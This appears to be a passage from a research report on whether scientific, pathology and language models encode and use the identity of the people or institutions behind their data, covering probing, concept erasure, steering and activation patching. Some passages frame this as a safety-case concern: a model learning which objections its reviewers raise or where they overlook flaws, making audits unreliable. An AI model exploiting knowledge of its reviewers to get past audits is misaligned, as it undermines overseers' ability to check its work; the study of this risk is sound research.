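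Camargo and colleagues used a different method. They trained a network to place plasmids and laboratories in the same mathematical space, with each plasmid close to the laboratory that made it and far from the others. The right laboratory was among the ten nearest for 90.39 per cent of the test plasmids. New laboratories can be added without retraining the network. In one experiment, Camargo and colleagues left 50 laboratories out of training and then represented each by a single plasmid. When they tested the network on these laboratories' other plasmids, the right laboratory was among the top seven in half of the cases, but a list would have needed about 685 names to include the right one 90 per cent of the time.

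Deleting a group of reviewers' work from the training files may not be enough to protect them, because a model that has learned how laboratories differ in general may need only one example to begin recognising a new laboratory. However, the networks in these studies were trained with laboratory labels, which a human-free system would not have.

Crook and colleagues warn that the problem is easier with Addgene than it would be in practice, because Addgene is a large, well-organised collection of similar sequences with known makers. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), plasmids were still the usual training material five years after the competition.

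Later work on a model that generates new plasmids is more relevant to a human-free system. The model has 110 million parameters and was trained on about 153,000 sequences from Addgene. *PlasmidGPT* (2026) reports that the model's internal representations of plasmids can be used to predict the laboratory of origin better than any earlier method. A model built to write DNA had therefore kept information about who designed the DNA it learned from, much as models trained on tissue images keep signatures of the hospitals that supplied the images.

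### Authors in scientific prose

A model trained on scientific papers has more evidence about who produced them, because authors choose their words and citations as well as their subjects. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a network to identify who wrote anonymous papers. They used papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work, and chose 2,070 authors with about a hundred papers each. They removed the title, names and affiliations at the top of every paper.

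The network identified an author of the paper 70.0 per cent of the time from the full text. Adding the names of the researchers cited in the references raised this to 73.4 per cent. With the cited names alone, it succeeded 54.3 per cent of the time, which fell to 43.3 per cent when Bauersfeld and colleagues removed self-citations. A developer who deletes author lists and bibliographies from scientific papers would therefore leave most of the evidence of who wrote them.

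These figures don't separate an author's style from their subject. Bauersfeld and colleagues divided each author's papers at random between training and testing, so the network could have learned from one paper in a series and then recognised the next.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave general language models much less text. The models had to choose a paper's last author from five names using only its title and abstract, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, and Gloire and Mitra removed any they found to have earlier versions. One model was right 69 per cent of the time when the four wrong names were random researchers, and 42 per cent when they were researchers who worked on similar topics. A second model was right 37 per cent of the time with a more closely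 matched set of names.

The fall from 69 to 42 per cent suggests that much of the signal comes from who works on which topics. Gloire and Mitra attribute the signal that remains after matching by topic to the way researchers frame their problems, but finer differences in topic could also explain it.

They also report that the better model was nearly four times as accurate as people, but that comparison is weak because their twenty graduate researchers did worse than chance. The researchers chose the right author out of five only 11 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Their first four choices included the author in only 61 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 80 per cent. Either something in the abstracts misled them or something was wrong with the task.

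Unlike the chemistry classifier, the language models needed no training in attributing papers. They could connect a name to a topic because their ordinary training text had already connected them. But this knowledge was hard to use without a list of candidates. When Gloire and Mitra asked models to name likely authors without one, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

### Why better science can reward knowledge of scientists

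In all of these cases, information about people is a by-product that a developer would be happy to lose. But sometimes a scientific model makes better predictions because it takes account of people. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built models that predict discoveries from where researchers work and with whom. They reasoned that somebody has to think of a discovery before making it. A chemist who has worked with a material, or whose co-author has, is more likely to wonder whether that material has some useful property.

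Their method simulates this with random walks through the literature. Each walk starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity, a kind of electric polarisation useful in sensors. It moves to a random paper that mentions the property, then to a material or author in that paper, then to another paper with the same material or author, and so on. Materials that many walks connect to the property score highly, and the model predicts that the top 50 have the property.

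Sourati and Evans ran the method on papers published before 2001 and checked its predictions against those published up to 2018. For three properties of energy materials, it was right about twice as often on average as an earlier model that learned from the words in abstracts. For new uses of existing drugs it was right 43 per cent more often than a comparable model without information about researchers. For COVID-19, 38 per cent of the treatments it proposed entered clinical trials within a year, against 10 per cent for a model based on content alone. (Sourati and Evans describe the gain as up to 400 per cent, but going from 10 to 38 is an increase of 280 per cent.)

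The same approach can predict who will make the discoveries. For two of the three energy properties, 40 per cent of the 50 researchers it ranked highest published a relevant discovery within a year. For the third, which concerns solar cells, 20 per cent did. These predictions cover what particular people will do but not how they would judge a proposal.

Only part of the improvement comes from information about researchers. When Sourati and Evans removed authors from the walks, leaving only materials and properties, the method still clearly outperformed the earlier model of energy materials, and in some cases it did about as well as the version with authors. They found that information about researchers helps most on subjects with little literature.

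The test also rewards knowledge of people. A prediction counts as a success if scientists later publish it or, for COVID-19, start a trial. A prediction of an excellent drug counts as a failure if nobody thinks of testing it. A model that predicts research fashions well will therefore do well on such a test whether or not it has learned any more chemistry.

Another of Sourati and Evans's experiments avoids this objection. They used their information about researchers in reverse, to find plausible ideas that scientists were unlikely to have. They judged these ideas with scores that don't depend on what anyone published, such as physical calculations of a material's properties. With a moderate preference for neglected ideas, the average scores were higher than those of published discoveries, but with a strong preference they fell sharply. If this result holds more widely, a developer who wants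 original science has a reason to teach a system where scientists tend not to look. That is uncomfortably close to the knowledge of blind spots that makes audits unreliable, although overlooking a research topic is different from overlooking a flaw in a design.

Newer evidence suggests that information about the researchers can add little when a model already knows a lot about the work. In *PreScience* (2026), Ajith, Singh and colleagues, including Evans, gave language models the main earlier papers behind a future AI paper and asked them to write its title and abstract. An automatic judge scored how close each result was to the real paper, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and 5.72 when it also received the authors' previous papers, with overlapping margins of error. But the future paper's authors had chosen the main earlier papers themselves, so the list already revealed a good deal about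 their plans.

How much a system gains from knowing about scientists depends on what its developers train it to predict. If they train it to propose ideas that experts will find promising, the right answers depend partly on the experts' tastes, so better training will teach the system more about those tastes.

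## What follows when a linear probe recovers an author or institution?

Most of the classifiers that identified chemists and laboratories were trained on labelled examples, whereas a linear probe tests what a network has learned without such labels. If any successful probe defeated the safety argument, decodability would be the strictest of the three thresholds. Networks that represent their inputs well usually cross it, for a reason largely unrelated to people.

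### Why good encoders keep traces of the source

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as a molecule or an image, into a list of numbers that other programs can use. Once its training is over, it computes these activations, *h*, from the input *X* and nothing else. The activations therefore cannot contain more information about the source *S* than the input does:

*I*(*S*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*)

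If the structure of a molecule narrows 64 laboratories down to four, no computation on that structure alone will narrow them down to two. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory.

The inequality only sets a maximum, but a good encoder comes close to it. If someone could reconstruct the molecule from its activations, the two sides would be equal, because the activations would retain everything in the molecule that identifies the laboratory. Developers who build an encoder for many later uses don't know which details those uses will need, so they train it to keep as many as it can. Developers have less reason to do this for a network that only predicts binding strength.

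Processing can still make information easier to read. A scanner may leave a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels, which a linear probe on the raw pixels would miss. If a network condenses that texture into a single number, a linear probe on the activations will detect it, even though the activations contain no more information about the scanner than the image did.

If developers try to remove such traces, they may also remove some chemical information where laboratories specialise. Suppose Laboratories A and B each made 100 molecules, and a certain ring occurs in 90 of A's and 10 of B's. Molecules with the ring bind 80 per cent of the time and molecules without it 20 per cent of the time, whoever made them. If an encoder records only whether the ring is present, a later model can predict binding correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a probe can identify the right laboratory 90 per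 cent of the time.

Making the record less reliable doesn't solve the problem. Let *a* be the chance that the encoder reports a ring when there is one, and *b* the chance that it reports a ring when there is none. A probe learns nothing about the laboratory only if such reports are equally common for both laboratories:

0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*

This is true only when *a* = *b*, in which case the report contains no information about the ring either. Accuracy then falls to 50 per cent for predictions of both the laboratory and binding. If both laboratories had used the ring in half of their molecules and differed only in the format of their data files, the developers could have removed the trace without making predictions of binding less accurate.

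### Recognising the hospital in a tissue image

The best evidence comes from pathology foundation models, which are encoders trained on very large collections of tissue images and then used for many diagnostic tasks. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that the usual training methods are meant to capture any difference between images, including technical ones.

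De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. They chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centres that had each supplied tissue for at least three of those cancers. They took ten slides for each of the 20 available combinations of cancer and centre, and ten small patches from each slide, 2,000 patches in all. They also included SRA, a smaller model that its developers designed to be less sensitive to technical differences.

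For each model, de Jong and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, to predict the cancer type and the centre from the activations. They also calculated a robustness index, which compares how strongly the two shape the model's representation. These are some of the results:

| Model | Cancer type correct | Centre correct | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
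| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% | 1.2 |
| SRA | 48.6% | 69.2% | not given |

Always guessing the most common centre would have been right 25 per cent of the time, as would always guessing the most common cancer type. Because the centres supplied different numbers of patches, identifying a patch's centre takes about 2.3 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, an error rate of 0.7 per cent leaves at most about 0.07 of those bits uncertain. Phikon-v2's activations therefore contain nearly all the information about which of the five centres a patch came from. The ChEMBL classifier removed only about half of the uncertainty about a molecule's author.

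The comparison with cancer type is less fair than it looks, because some patches may not contain enough information to identify the cancer, whereas every patch has been through the centre's staining and scanning. De Jong and colleagues also don't say whether they kept patches from the same slide together when splitting the data for testing. If patches from one slide were in both the training and test sets, a probe could have recognised individual slides, which would have raised both scores.

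Models that were better at identifying cancer type also tended to be better at identifying the centre, and SRA did worst on both. One explanation is that a detailed representation preserves everything. De Jong and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that some of the success on cancer type depends on recognising the centre and would disappear at a new hospital.

### Neighbours from the same hospital

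The robustness index depends on which patches the model treats as similar. For each patch, de Jong and colleagues found the 50 others with the most similar activations, its nearest neighbours. They then added up the results for all patches:

*R* = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Suppose that 25 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its cancer type and its centre, 5 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the centre, and 5 share neither. The index is then (25 + 5) / (25 + 15) = 0.75, close to Phikon-v2's score. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, which means its neighbours matched more often on cancer type than on centre. De Jong and colleagues describe the ideal score as infinite, but on these data a model that encoded nothing about the centre would score only about 4, because a quarter of the patches with the same cancer type would still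 share a centre.

These neighbourhoods affect diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues used a simple classifier that labels a new patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, and looked at which neighbours were responsible when the vote was wrong. The test covered only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied tissue. If the centre made no difference, one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones did. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the voting classifier got wrong in this way, so the problem isn't confined to one kind of classifier.

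PathoROB, the larger benchmark that Kömen and colleagues built, covers 28 types of tissue or disease and 34 medical centres. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the hospital could be identified with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy from the 20 models they tested. In one case, a model confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Kömen and colleagues reduced such errors by standardising the colours of the images or correcting the activations afterwards, but couldn't eliminate them.

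PathoROB has its own robustness index, which ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither:

*RI* = *SO* / (*SO* + *OS*)

*SO* counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and *OS* counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. The neighbourhood that scored 0.75 on the original index scores 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.25 on the PathoROB index. When the two kinds of neighbour are equally common, the original index is 1 and the PathoROB index is 0.5. Virchow2's 1.2 in the table and its average of about 0.86 on PathoROB are therefore on different scales, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the model had become worse. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports PathoROB scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models.

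### A better index and a readable hospital

Fine-tuning can raise these scores. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, applied one procedure to ten models and raised their mean PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.47 to 0.81. They also clustered Phikon-v2's activations into groups without labels, using images from five Dutch centres not used in the fine-tuning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups' agreement with the centres fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while their agreement with whether the tissue contained cancer rose from 0.00 to 0.67.

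The fine-tuned model may still encode the centre, because neighbourhoods and unlabelled groups depend mostly on large differences between activations, while a probe can pick out a small one. Suppose patches of the same cancer type typically lie 10 units apart in activation space. Suppose also that changing the centre shifts a patch by half a unit, always in the same direction, and that nothing else moves patches by more than a tenth of a unit in that direction. The shift would barely affect which patches are neighbours, so the index could be excellent, yet a linear probe could use that direction to identify the centre almost every time. In the table, Virchow2 has the best index, yet a probe still identified the centre for 95.7 per cent of its patches.

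In their main text, Filiot and colleagues do not report probing for the centre after fine-tuning. Neither does *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a later study that used public images of the same tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Its method trains a model to match a spot of tissue across two of these conditions while distinguishing it from other spots. The index rose for all seven models, in most cases to about 0.9. The researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, report "fewer signs of dataset-specific information" after similar training, which implies that some remained. Both larger studies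 released some of their fine-tuned models, so other researchers could probe them for the centre.

The study of 13 stains and seven scanners also had the problem of the specialised laboratories. On one set of classification tasks built from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the fine-tuned models' scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. In that collection, each code for the source of a tissue sample stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the code's signature can identify the cancer without using features of the disease. The fine-tuned models may have lost this shortcut or useful biological information, and the experiments could not distinguish between the two.

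### When a positive result means something

A linear probe with enough adjustable weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with its input. Virchow2's full output has 2,560 numbers per patch. De Jong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so each probe learned from about 1,600 patches. With so few patches, a probe on the full output can fit almost any labels. Researchers therefore have to score a probe on data it hasn't seen. They can also shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and check that its score on new data falls to chance. If it doesn't, something has leaked from the training data into the test.

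Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, can detect subtler problems. The tester invents labels that are random but consistent. For tissue, they would assign each slide a made-up centre, shared by all ten of its patches. If a probe can predict the made-up centre of new patches, it must be recognising slides, because patches with the same made-up centre have nothing else in common. This would settle whether slide recognition raised de Jong and colleagues' scores.

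As with molecules, guessing is too weak a baseline. A classifier that receives only the average colour of each patch might identify the centre very well. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's success would be little evidence of what the network had learned. Another useful baseline is an untrained network with the same design but random weights. De Jong and colleagues report neither, so on a strict reading they have shown that the centre can be read from the network, but not that training made it easier to read.

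A linear probe can work surprisingly well on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A network with random weights computes many arbitrary combinations of its input, and with enough of them, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth property of that input. In their simulation, a linear probe could recover two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with a layer only about 100 units wide.

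They found a smaller effect in DINOv3, a general image model they tested on simple drawings of people and animals. A probe on the trained model explained 88 per cent of the variation in where the figures stood. On an untrained copy, it explained 33 per cent, or 66 per cent once they tuned the probe better. Training did make a difference, but someone who saw only the 66 per cent score could easily have credited it to learning.

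A probe predicts a property from the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend also running the reverse test, which measures how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. In DINOv3, the positions explained 18 per cent of the variation, against 2 per cent in the untrained copy. The positions were easy to read, but most of the variation came from something else. The researchers also trained a probe on drawings in one style and tested it on another. The correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and for the untrained network from 0.51 to 0.23, so part of what the probe had learned was specific to the style.

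Both tests would be useful for source variables. De Jong and colleagues' index already resembles the reverse test, because it shows whether the centre strongly affects which patches are similar. To test transfer, researchers could train a probe for the centre on breast tissue and try it on colon tissue. Success would suggest that the network represents a centre's staining the same way across organs, while failure would suggest that the probe had learned clues specific to breast tissue.

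A developer should subtract these baselines when measuring what the network has learned, but not when measuring what someone could extract from its activations. If the average colour of a patch reveals the hospital, for example, the network may have learned nothing special about hospitals, but the information is still available to any larger system that uses those activations.

### Failed probes and hidden information

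Suppose two of a network's activations are always either +1 or −1. They match for Laboratory A's molecules and differ for Laboratory B's, and all four combinations are equally common. Each activation is then positive half of the time for both laboratories, so a linear probe trained in the usual way will give both activations a weight of zero and do no better than chance. The product of the two activations identifies the laboratory every time, since it is +1 for Laboratory A and −1 for Laboratory B, but a weighted sum cannot compute that product.

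Networks sometimes store information in a form that a linear probe mostly misses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small network to do division in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network's non-linear final stage reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but in some training runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. They argue that this is less likely to happen to information that has to pass through a linear stage, because that stage must be able to use it. Most language models have a linear final stage, so probes should work well on whatever the models use to choose the next word. This argument does not cover a source variable that plays no part in that choice.

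A linear probe can miss information even when the network stores it in linear form. If a network stores more properties than it has activations, the properties have to share activations, and Kutluozen and colleagues note that a linear probe may then fail. A probe could also easily miss a weak signal if there is too little test data. With five equally common centres and 400 independent test patches, random guessing would score 20 per cent, give or take about 2 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger when several patches come from the same slide, because they are not independent.

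A probe can detect only the variable it was trained to predict. If a tester probes for the laboratory and finds nothing, the activations might still encode the year, the funder or the student who ran the experiment. Developers of a safety case would most like to rule out information about their reviewers, but the reviewers may have produced none of the data, which leaves the tester without labels to train on. Stronger probes and longer lists of variables make a negative result more convincing, but no list can cover every fact about people that might matter.

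### Erasing the source

If a probe does find the source, developers can try to remove it from the activations, which researchers call concept erasure. The linear version makes the average activations the same for every laboratory. This guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores the molecule and gives the same answer every time. A linear probe's scores are weighted sums of the activations, so its average scores are also the same for every laboratory. Because the usual training losses are convex, replacing each laboratory's scores with their average never increases the loss.

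This guarantee holds only for linear probes on the layer that the developers adjusted, and only for data like those they used to calculate the averages. In the example with the two numbers, each number already averages zero for both laboratories, so linear erasure would change nothing and multiplying the numbers would still reveal the laboratory. The later layers of a network are non-linear, so they could recover it in the same way. Developers can instead train the network against a non-linear adversary, as in Garrabrant's example from credit scoring, but then they know only that this adversary failed.

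Linear erasure works best on a trace that shifts all activations in the same direction by the same amount. Filiot and colleagues found that changing the scanner shifts the activations of H-Optimus-0, another pathology model, in almost exactly this way. But they concluded from the model's behaviour at different layers that such corrections can reduce the scanner's effect but not remove it. When laboratories specialise, erasure also removes information about their specialties. In the ring example, the averages of Laboratories A and B differ because one uses the ring more often, so making the averages equal removes the information about the ring.

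### A staining signature and a model of a person

A test that passes a model only if probes cannot recover the author or institution would reject all 20 of the models that Kömen and colleagues tested. It would also accept an encoder that gives the same output for every image. A developer could reasonably set this requirement only where the trace of the author or institution is separate from the science, as with the format of a data file.

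Probes are much more useful for screening. Developers can start screening before training because, by the data-processing inequality, a network cannot extract the source of an input if the input doesn't reveal it. They can run strong classifiers, including non-linear ones, on the data to find traces of the source, then remove those that are easy to remove. After training, they can compare networks trained on filtered and unfiltered data. If a probe recovers something close to the review process, such as which chemist approved a design, developers know to test whether the network uses it.

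This screening concerns the source of the network's current input, but a network can also store general knowledge in its weights. A language model trained on chemistry papers may have learned which objections reviewers usually raise, and it would have that knowledge regardless of who wrote the paper it is processing. A probe for authors could fail completely on such a model even though the safety case was already seriously weakened.

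Conversely, a probe can identify hospitals almost perfectly in a network that encodes nothing about the people who work there. Among the five Dutch centres in Filiot and colleagues' study, three used the same type of scanner, and before fine-tuning their images formed a single cluster in Phikon-v2's activations. The other two centres each had a different scanner, and each formed its own cluster. Much of a hospital's apparent signature therefore probably comes from its scanner. A new scanner would change the signature even if the pathologists' views stayed the same, whereas replacing all the pathologists would not change it if the hospital kept its scanner, dyes and procedures.

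The tester, not the network, supplies the hospitals' names when training the probe. The network only represents some images as more alike than others. A human model, by contrast, has to follow what people believe, approve of or do.

If the training data also contain people's judgements, a network can learn to associate a staining signature with those judgements. Suppose two hospitals send equal numbers of borderline cases, and pathologists call 70 per cent of them malignant at one hospital and 30 per cent at the other. A network trained to reproduce these diagnoses, with no other clue to them, will be right half of the time if it ignores the hospital, and 70 per cent of the time if it identifies the hospital from the stain and predicts the more common diagnosis there. Training therefore favours connecting the stain with how the hospital's pathologists judge, but recovering the hospital with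 a probe does not show whether the network has learned that connection.

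## Does the model use what it encodes about people?

Behavioural use, the second threshold, requires the encoded source to affect the model's outputs. Neither a probe nor observation alone can establish this. The chemistry network might, for example, predict stronger binding for Laboratory 12's molecules than for Laboratory 40's simply because Laboratory 12 makes better binders. To test whether the source itself matters, researchers have to change it, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes.

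### Changing the byline

The simplest test leaves the network alone and changes its input. A tester gives a language model a paper under Laboratory 12's byline, asks it to rate the evidence, and then repeats the request with Laboratory 40's byline on the same text. If *f* is the rating and *x* the text, the tester calculates the difference for many papers and takes the average:

effect = average of [*f*(*x*, Laboratory 12) − *f*(*x*, Laboratory 40)]

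The average difference can be zero even when the name has a large effect. The model might rate half of the papers a point higher under Laboratory 12's name and the other half a point lower, so the tester should look at the individual differences too. Language models also react to meaningless changes, and swapping two invented names shows how much of the effect is this kind of noise.

A clear effect shows that the rating depends on the name, but not why. Laboratory 12 may have better instruments, in which case a careful human reader would also trust its results more. If there is no effect, the rating doesn't depend on the printed name, but the model may still identify the laboratory from its methods or prose. The test also doesn't work on a network that accepts only molecules, because only the structure could indicate the laboratory, and changing the structure changes the molecule.

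When the clue is in the style of a text, a tester can rewrite the text. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* with dense retrievers, which are search systems that turn each query and document into a list of numbers and return the documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's. They studied the identities of groups of people asking questions, not named researchers.

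For the political part of the study, a language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair concerned the same news story from the same angle, but one sounded left-wing and the other right-wing. The retrievers searched about 17,000 articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. Tang and colleagues scored the first ten results like this:

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

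All five retrievers favoured the asker's own side, with an average difference within a pair of 0.023 to 0.045. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the smallest average difference equals one such replacement in about every nine pairs. In the medical part, Tang and colleagues used software to rewrite 4,999 patients' questions with features of African American Language, and every retriever then ranked the doctor's original answer lower on average.

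The paired queries sometimes call for different information. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-wing query is about how a rise would reduce poverty and the right-wing one is about what it would cost small businesses, so a good search system might well return different articles. The medical rewrites stay closer to the original content, but the software also introduced unnatural errors, and Tang and colleagues think the measured effect is probably too large.

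The BM25 result is a bigger problem for inferring use from such a test. BM25, an older search method included for comparison, only matches words and has no internal representation of the asker. Its political difference was still 0.043, larger than that of all but one of the dense retrievers.

Tang and colleagues tried to subtract the effect of vocabulary by scoring how strongly each query's words were associated with one side. Most of the difference remained for the dense retrievers, but it also remained for BM25, which uses only words and kept 0.038 of its 0.043. The correction must therefore miss much of the effect of vocabulary. Linear probes recovered political lean and dialect from the dense retrievers' activations, which Tang and colleagues rightly call "a prerequisite for, not proof of" an effect beyond vocabulary. To prove that the retrievers use this information, they would have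 had to change the activations.

### Changing the activations

One way to test whether the model uses an encoded variable is to remove it and compare the outputs, which researchers call amnesic probing. They run each molecule through the network normally, then run it again, erasing information about the laboratory from the activations at some layer before the later layers process them. As a control, they remove an equally large but arbitrary part of the activations, because almost any damage changes the output a little.

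Removing information can mislead a tester when laboratories specialise. In the earlier example of two laboratories and a ring of atoms, linearly erasing the laboratory would reduce accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. A tester might conclude that the model had relied on the laboratory, when it had relied only on chemistry. A tester could also make the opposite mistake when the output stays the same, because the network may have a second copy of the information in activations that the tester left alone, or in a form that linear erasure doesn't remove.

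Steering is a less destructive method. The tester subtracts Laboratory 12's average activations from Laboratory 40's to get a direction *v*, and pushes a molecule's activations *h* along it:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

If the rest of the network only takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights *u*, a push of size *α* along *v* changes the prediction by *α*(*u* · *v*). Suppose there are two activations and *v* = (1, 0), so a probe can read the laboratory from the first one. If *u* = (0, 1), no push along *v* changes the prediction, however accurate the probe is. If *u* = (0.6, 0.8), a push of one unit raises the prediction by 0.6.

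If pushing the activations along this direction changes the output, the later layers respond to it. This doesn't show that they respond to it in ordinary operation, because a large push can produce activations that no real molecule would. The direction may also carry chemical information, as it would in the ring example. Many directions have some effect on the output, so the tester has to compare the result with the effect of pushes along random directions.

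Swapping activations between two inputs, known as activation patching, avoids the need to define a direction. The tester copies some of the activations for one input, the donor, into the network while it processes another, the recipient, and measures how much of the difference between their outputs comes across:

share = (output after the swap − recipient's output) / (donor's output − recipient's output)

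If the network predicts 6.0 for the recipient, 7.0 for the donor and 6.8 after the swap, the share is 80 per cent. The tester must copy only some of a layer's activations, because copying all of them would make the later layers compute exactly the donor's output, and the tester would learn nothing.

A tester can learn whether a network uses the source of its data by swapping activations between two inputs, but only if the inputs differ in nothing else. Different molecules always differ in their chemistry too, but a pathologist can scan the same slide on two machines. If copying a few activations from one scan to the other changes the diagnosis, the network has used something about the scanner.

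Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, used swaps to study networks trained to judge whether the same authors wrote two scholarly passages. The networks had the same starting model, training data and training objective, and differed only in how they compared passages. One averaged its activations over all the words in each passage and compared the two averages. Another used late interaction, which matches each word's activations with the most similar ones in the other passage. When the networks searched a collection for passages by the same authors, late interaction put 48.5 per cent of the right ones among its first 20 results, compared with 12.1 per cent for averaging.

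Linear probes showed no corresponding difference. They recovered features of style, such as word length and punctuation, about equally well from both networks and from a general encoder not trained to identify authors. A probe for average word length explained about 58 per cent of the variation in all three. However, the probes used activations averaged over the passage, so they could have missed details that only a word-by-word comparison uses.

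For the swaps, Kulumba and colleagues processed a passage by the wrong authors and replaced its activations at one layer with those of a passage by the right authors. The averaging network usually ranked the passages correctly again if the swap was at layer 10 or later, while with late interaction the swap had to be at layer 16 or later. They conclude that the method of comparison determines where the network combines the evidence about authors. But a complete swap should restore the right ranking at every layer, so their swaps were presumably partial, and the layer numbers are hard to interpret without knowing in what way.

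These networks use signs of authorship because their task requires it, so the study doesn't show that a chemistry model would do the same. But the fourfold difference in performance does show that networks with nearly identical probe scores for style can differ greatly in how well they use it.

### Answers that ignore what the model encodes

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured both what language models encode about a text and what they answer when asked about it. Authorship in this study means only whether a human or an AI wrote the text, so the models did not have to identify a researcher or any other individual author.

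Laubrock tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters, all in German. Laubrock asked each model whether a human or an AI had written each text, and recorded how much more likely the model was to output "AI" than "human" as its next word. Laubrock also separately trained linear probes on the activations at the point where the model forms its answer.

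He scored both with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure of sensitivity that psychologists use for human judges. He calculated it from AUROC, which here measures how often an AI text gets a stronger preference for "AI" than a human text:

d′ = √2 × *z*(AUROC)

The function *z* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. An AUROC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. A negative d′ means that the model's preference for "AI" tends to be stronger on human texts than on AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot cause this, because it shifts the preference for every text equally and does not change how the texts rank.

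The probes did well and the answers did badly. The probe scores here are Laubrock's medians, and the scores for the answers are averages over the six models:

| Texts | Probes | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The information that the models failed to use was easy to detect, since a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did at least as well as the typical probe on all three kinds of text. The scores for the answers measure how strongly the models preferred an answer, not how often they were right. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts.

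Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), or by 0.29 when Laubrock included two other versions of the prompt. A fall of 0.34 would take a model from chance to an AUROC of about 0.41. The score fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, but results varied a good deal, and one model, OLMo 2, got better at judging chat messages.

After post-training, several models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chat messages as signs of AI. But in this collection, the students who wrote the human messages used more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages contained more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, but he could not test this directly.

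On another task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models had to judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and probes recovered the truth of these statements almost perfectly from every model. Post-training raised the d′ of OLMo 2's answers from 0.80 to 3.10, and that of another model, Apertus, from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible score. These two base models had probably responded to whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the word "not". Two other models had already answered perfectly before post-training.

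Laubrock steered OLMo 2 and Apertus on these statements by pushing their activations along the direction that separates true from false. This moved both models' answers the right way after the first stage of post-training, but had no clear effect in either model before it. He treats this as a check on the other results, not as separate proof.

To find where post-training had its effect, Laubrock copied activations between two versions of the same model as they processed the same prompt. On the textbook summaries, Apertus scored 0.43 before the first stage of post-training and −0.04 after it. Halfway through the network, he copied the earlier version's activations for the words of the text into the later version, and the score stayed close to zero, at −0.11. When he instead copied the activations for the question that follows the text, including the cue for the answer, the score rose to 0.41.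 At that depth, the change was in how the model uses the text when it processes the question.

The boundary was less clear in other cases. In Apertus's lower layers, the activations for the text also carried part of the change, and OLMo 2 had learned to encode negated statements themselves differently. Mixing versions can also produce behaviour that neither version has. A network that combined the first eight layers of the later Apertus with the remaining layers of the earlier one scored −0.50, worse than both.

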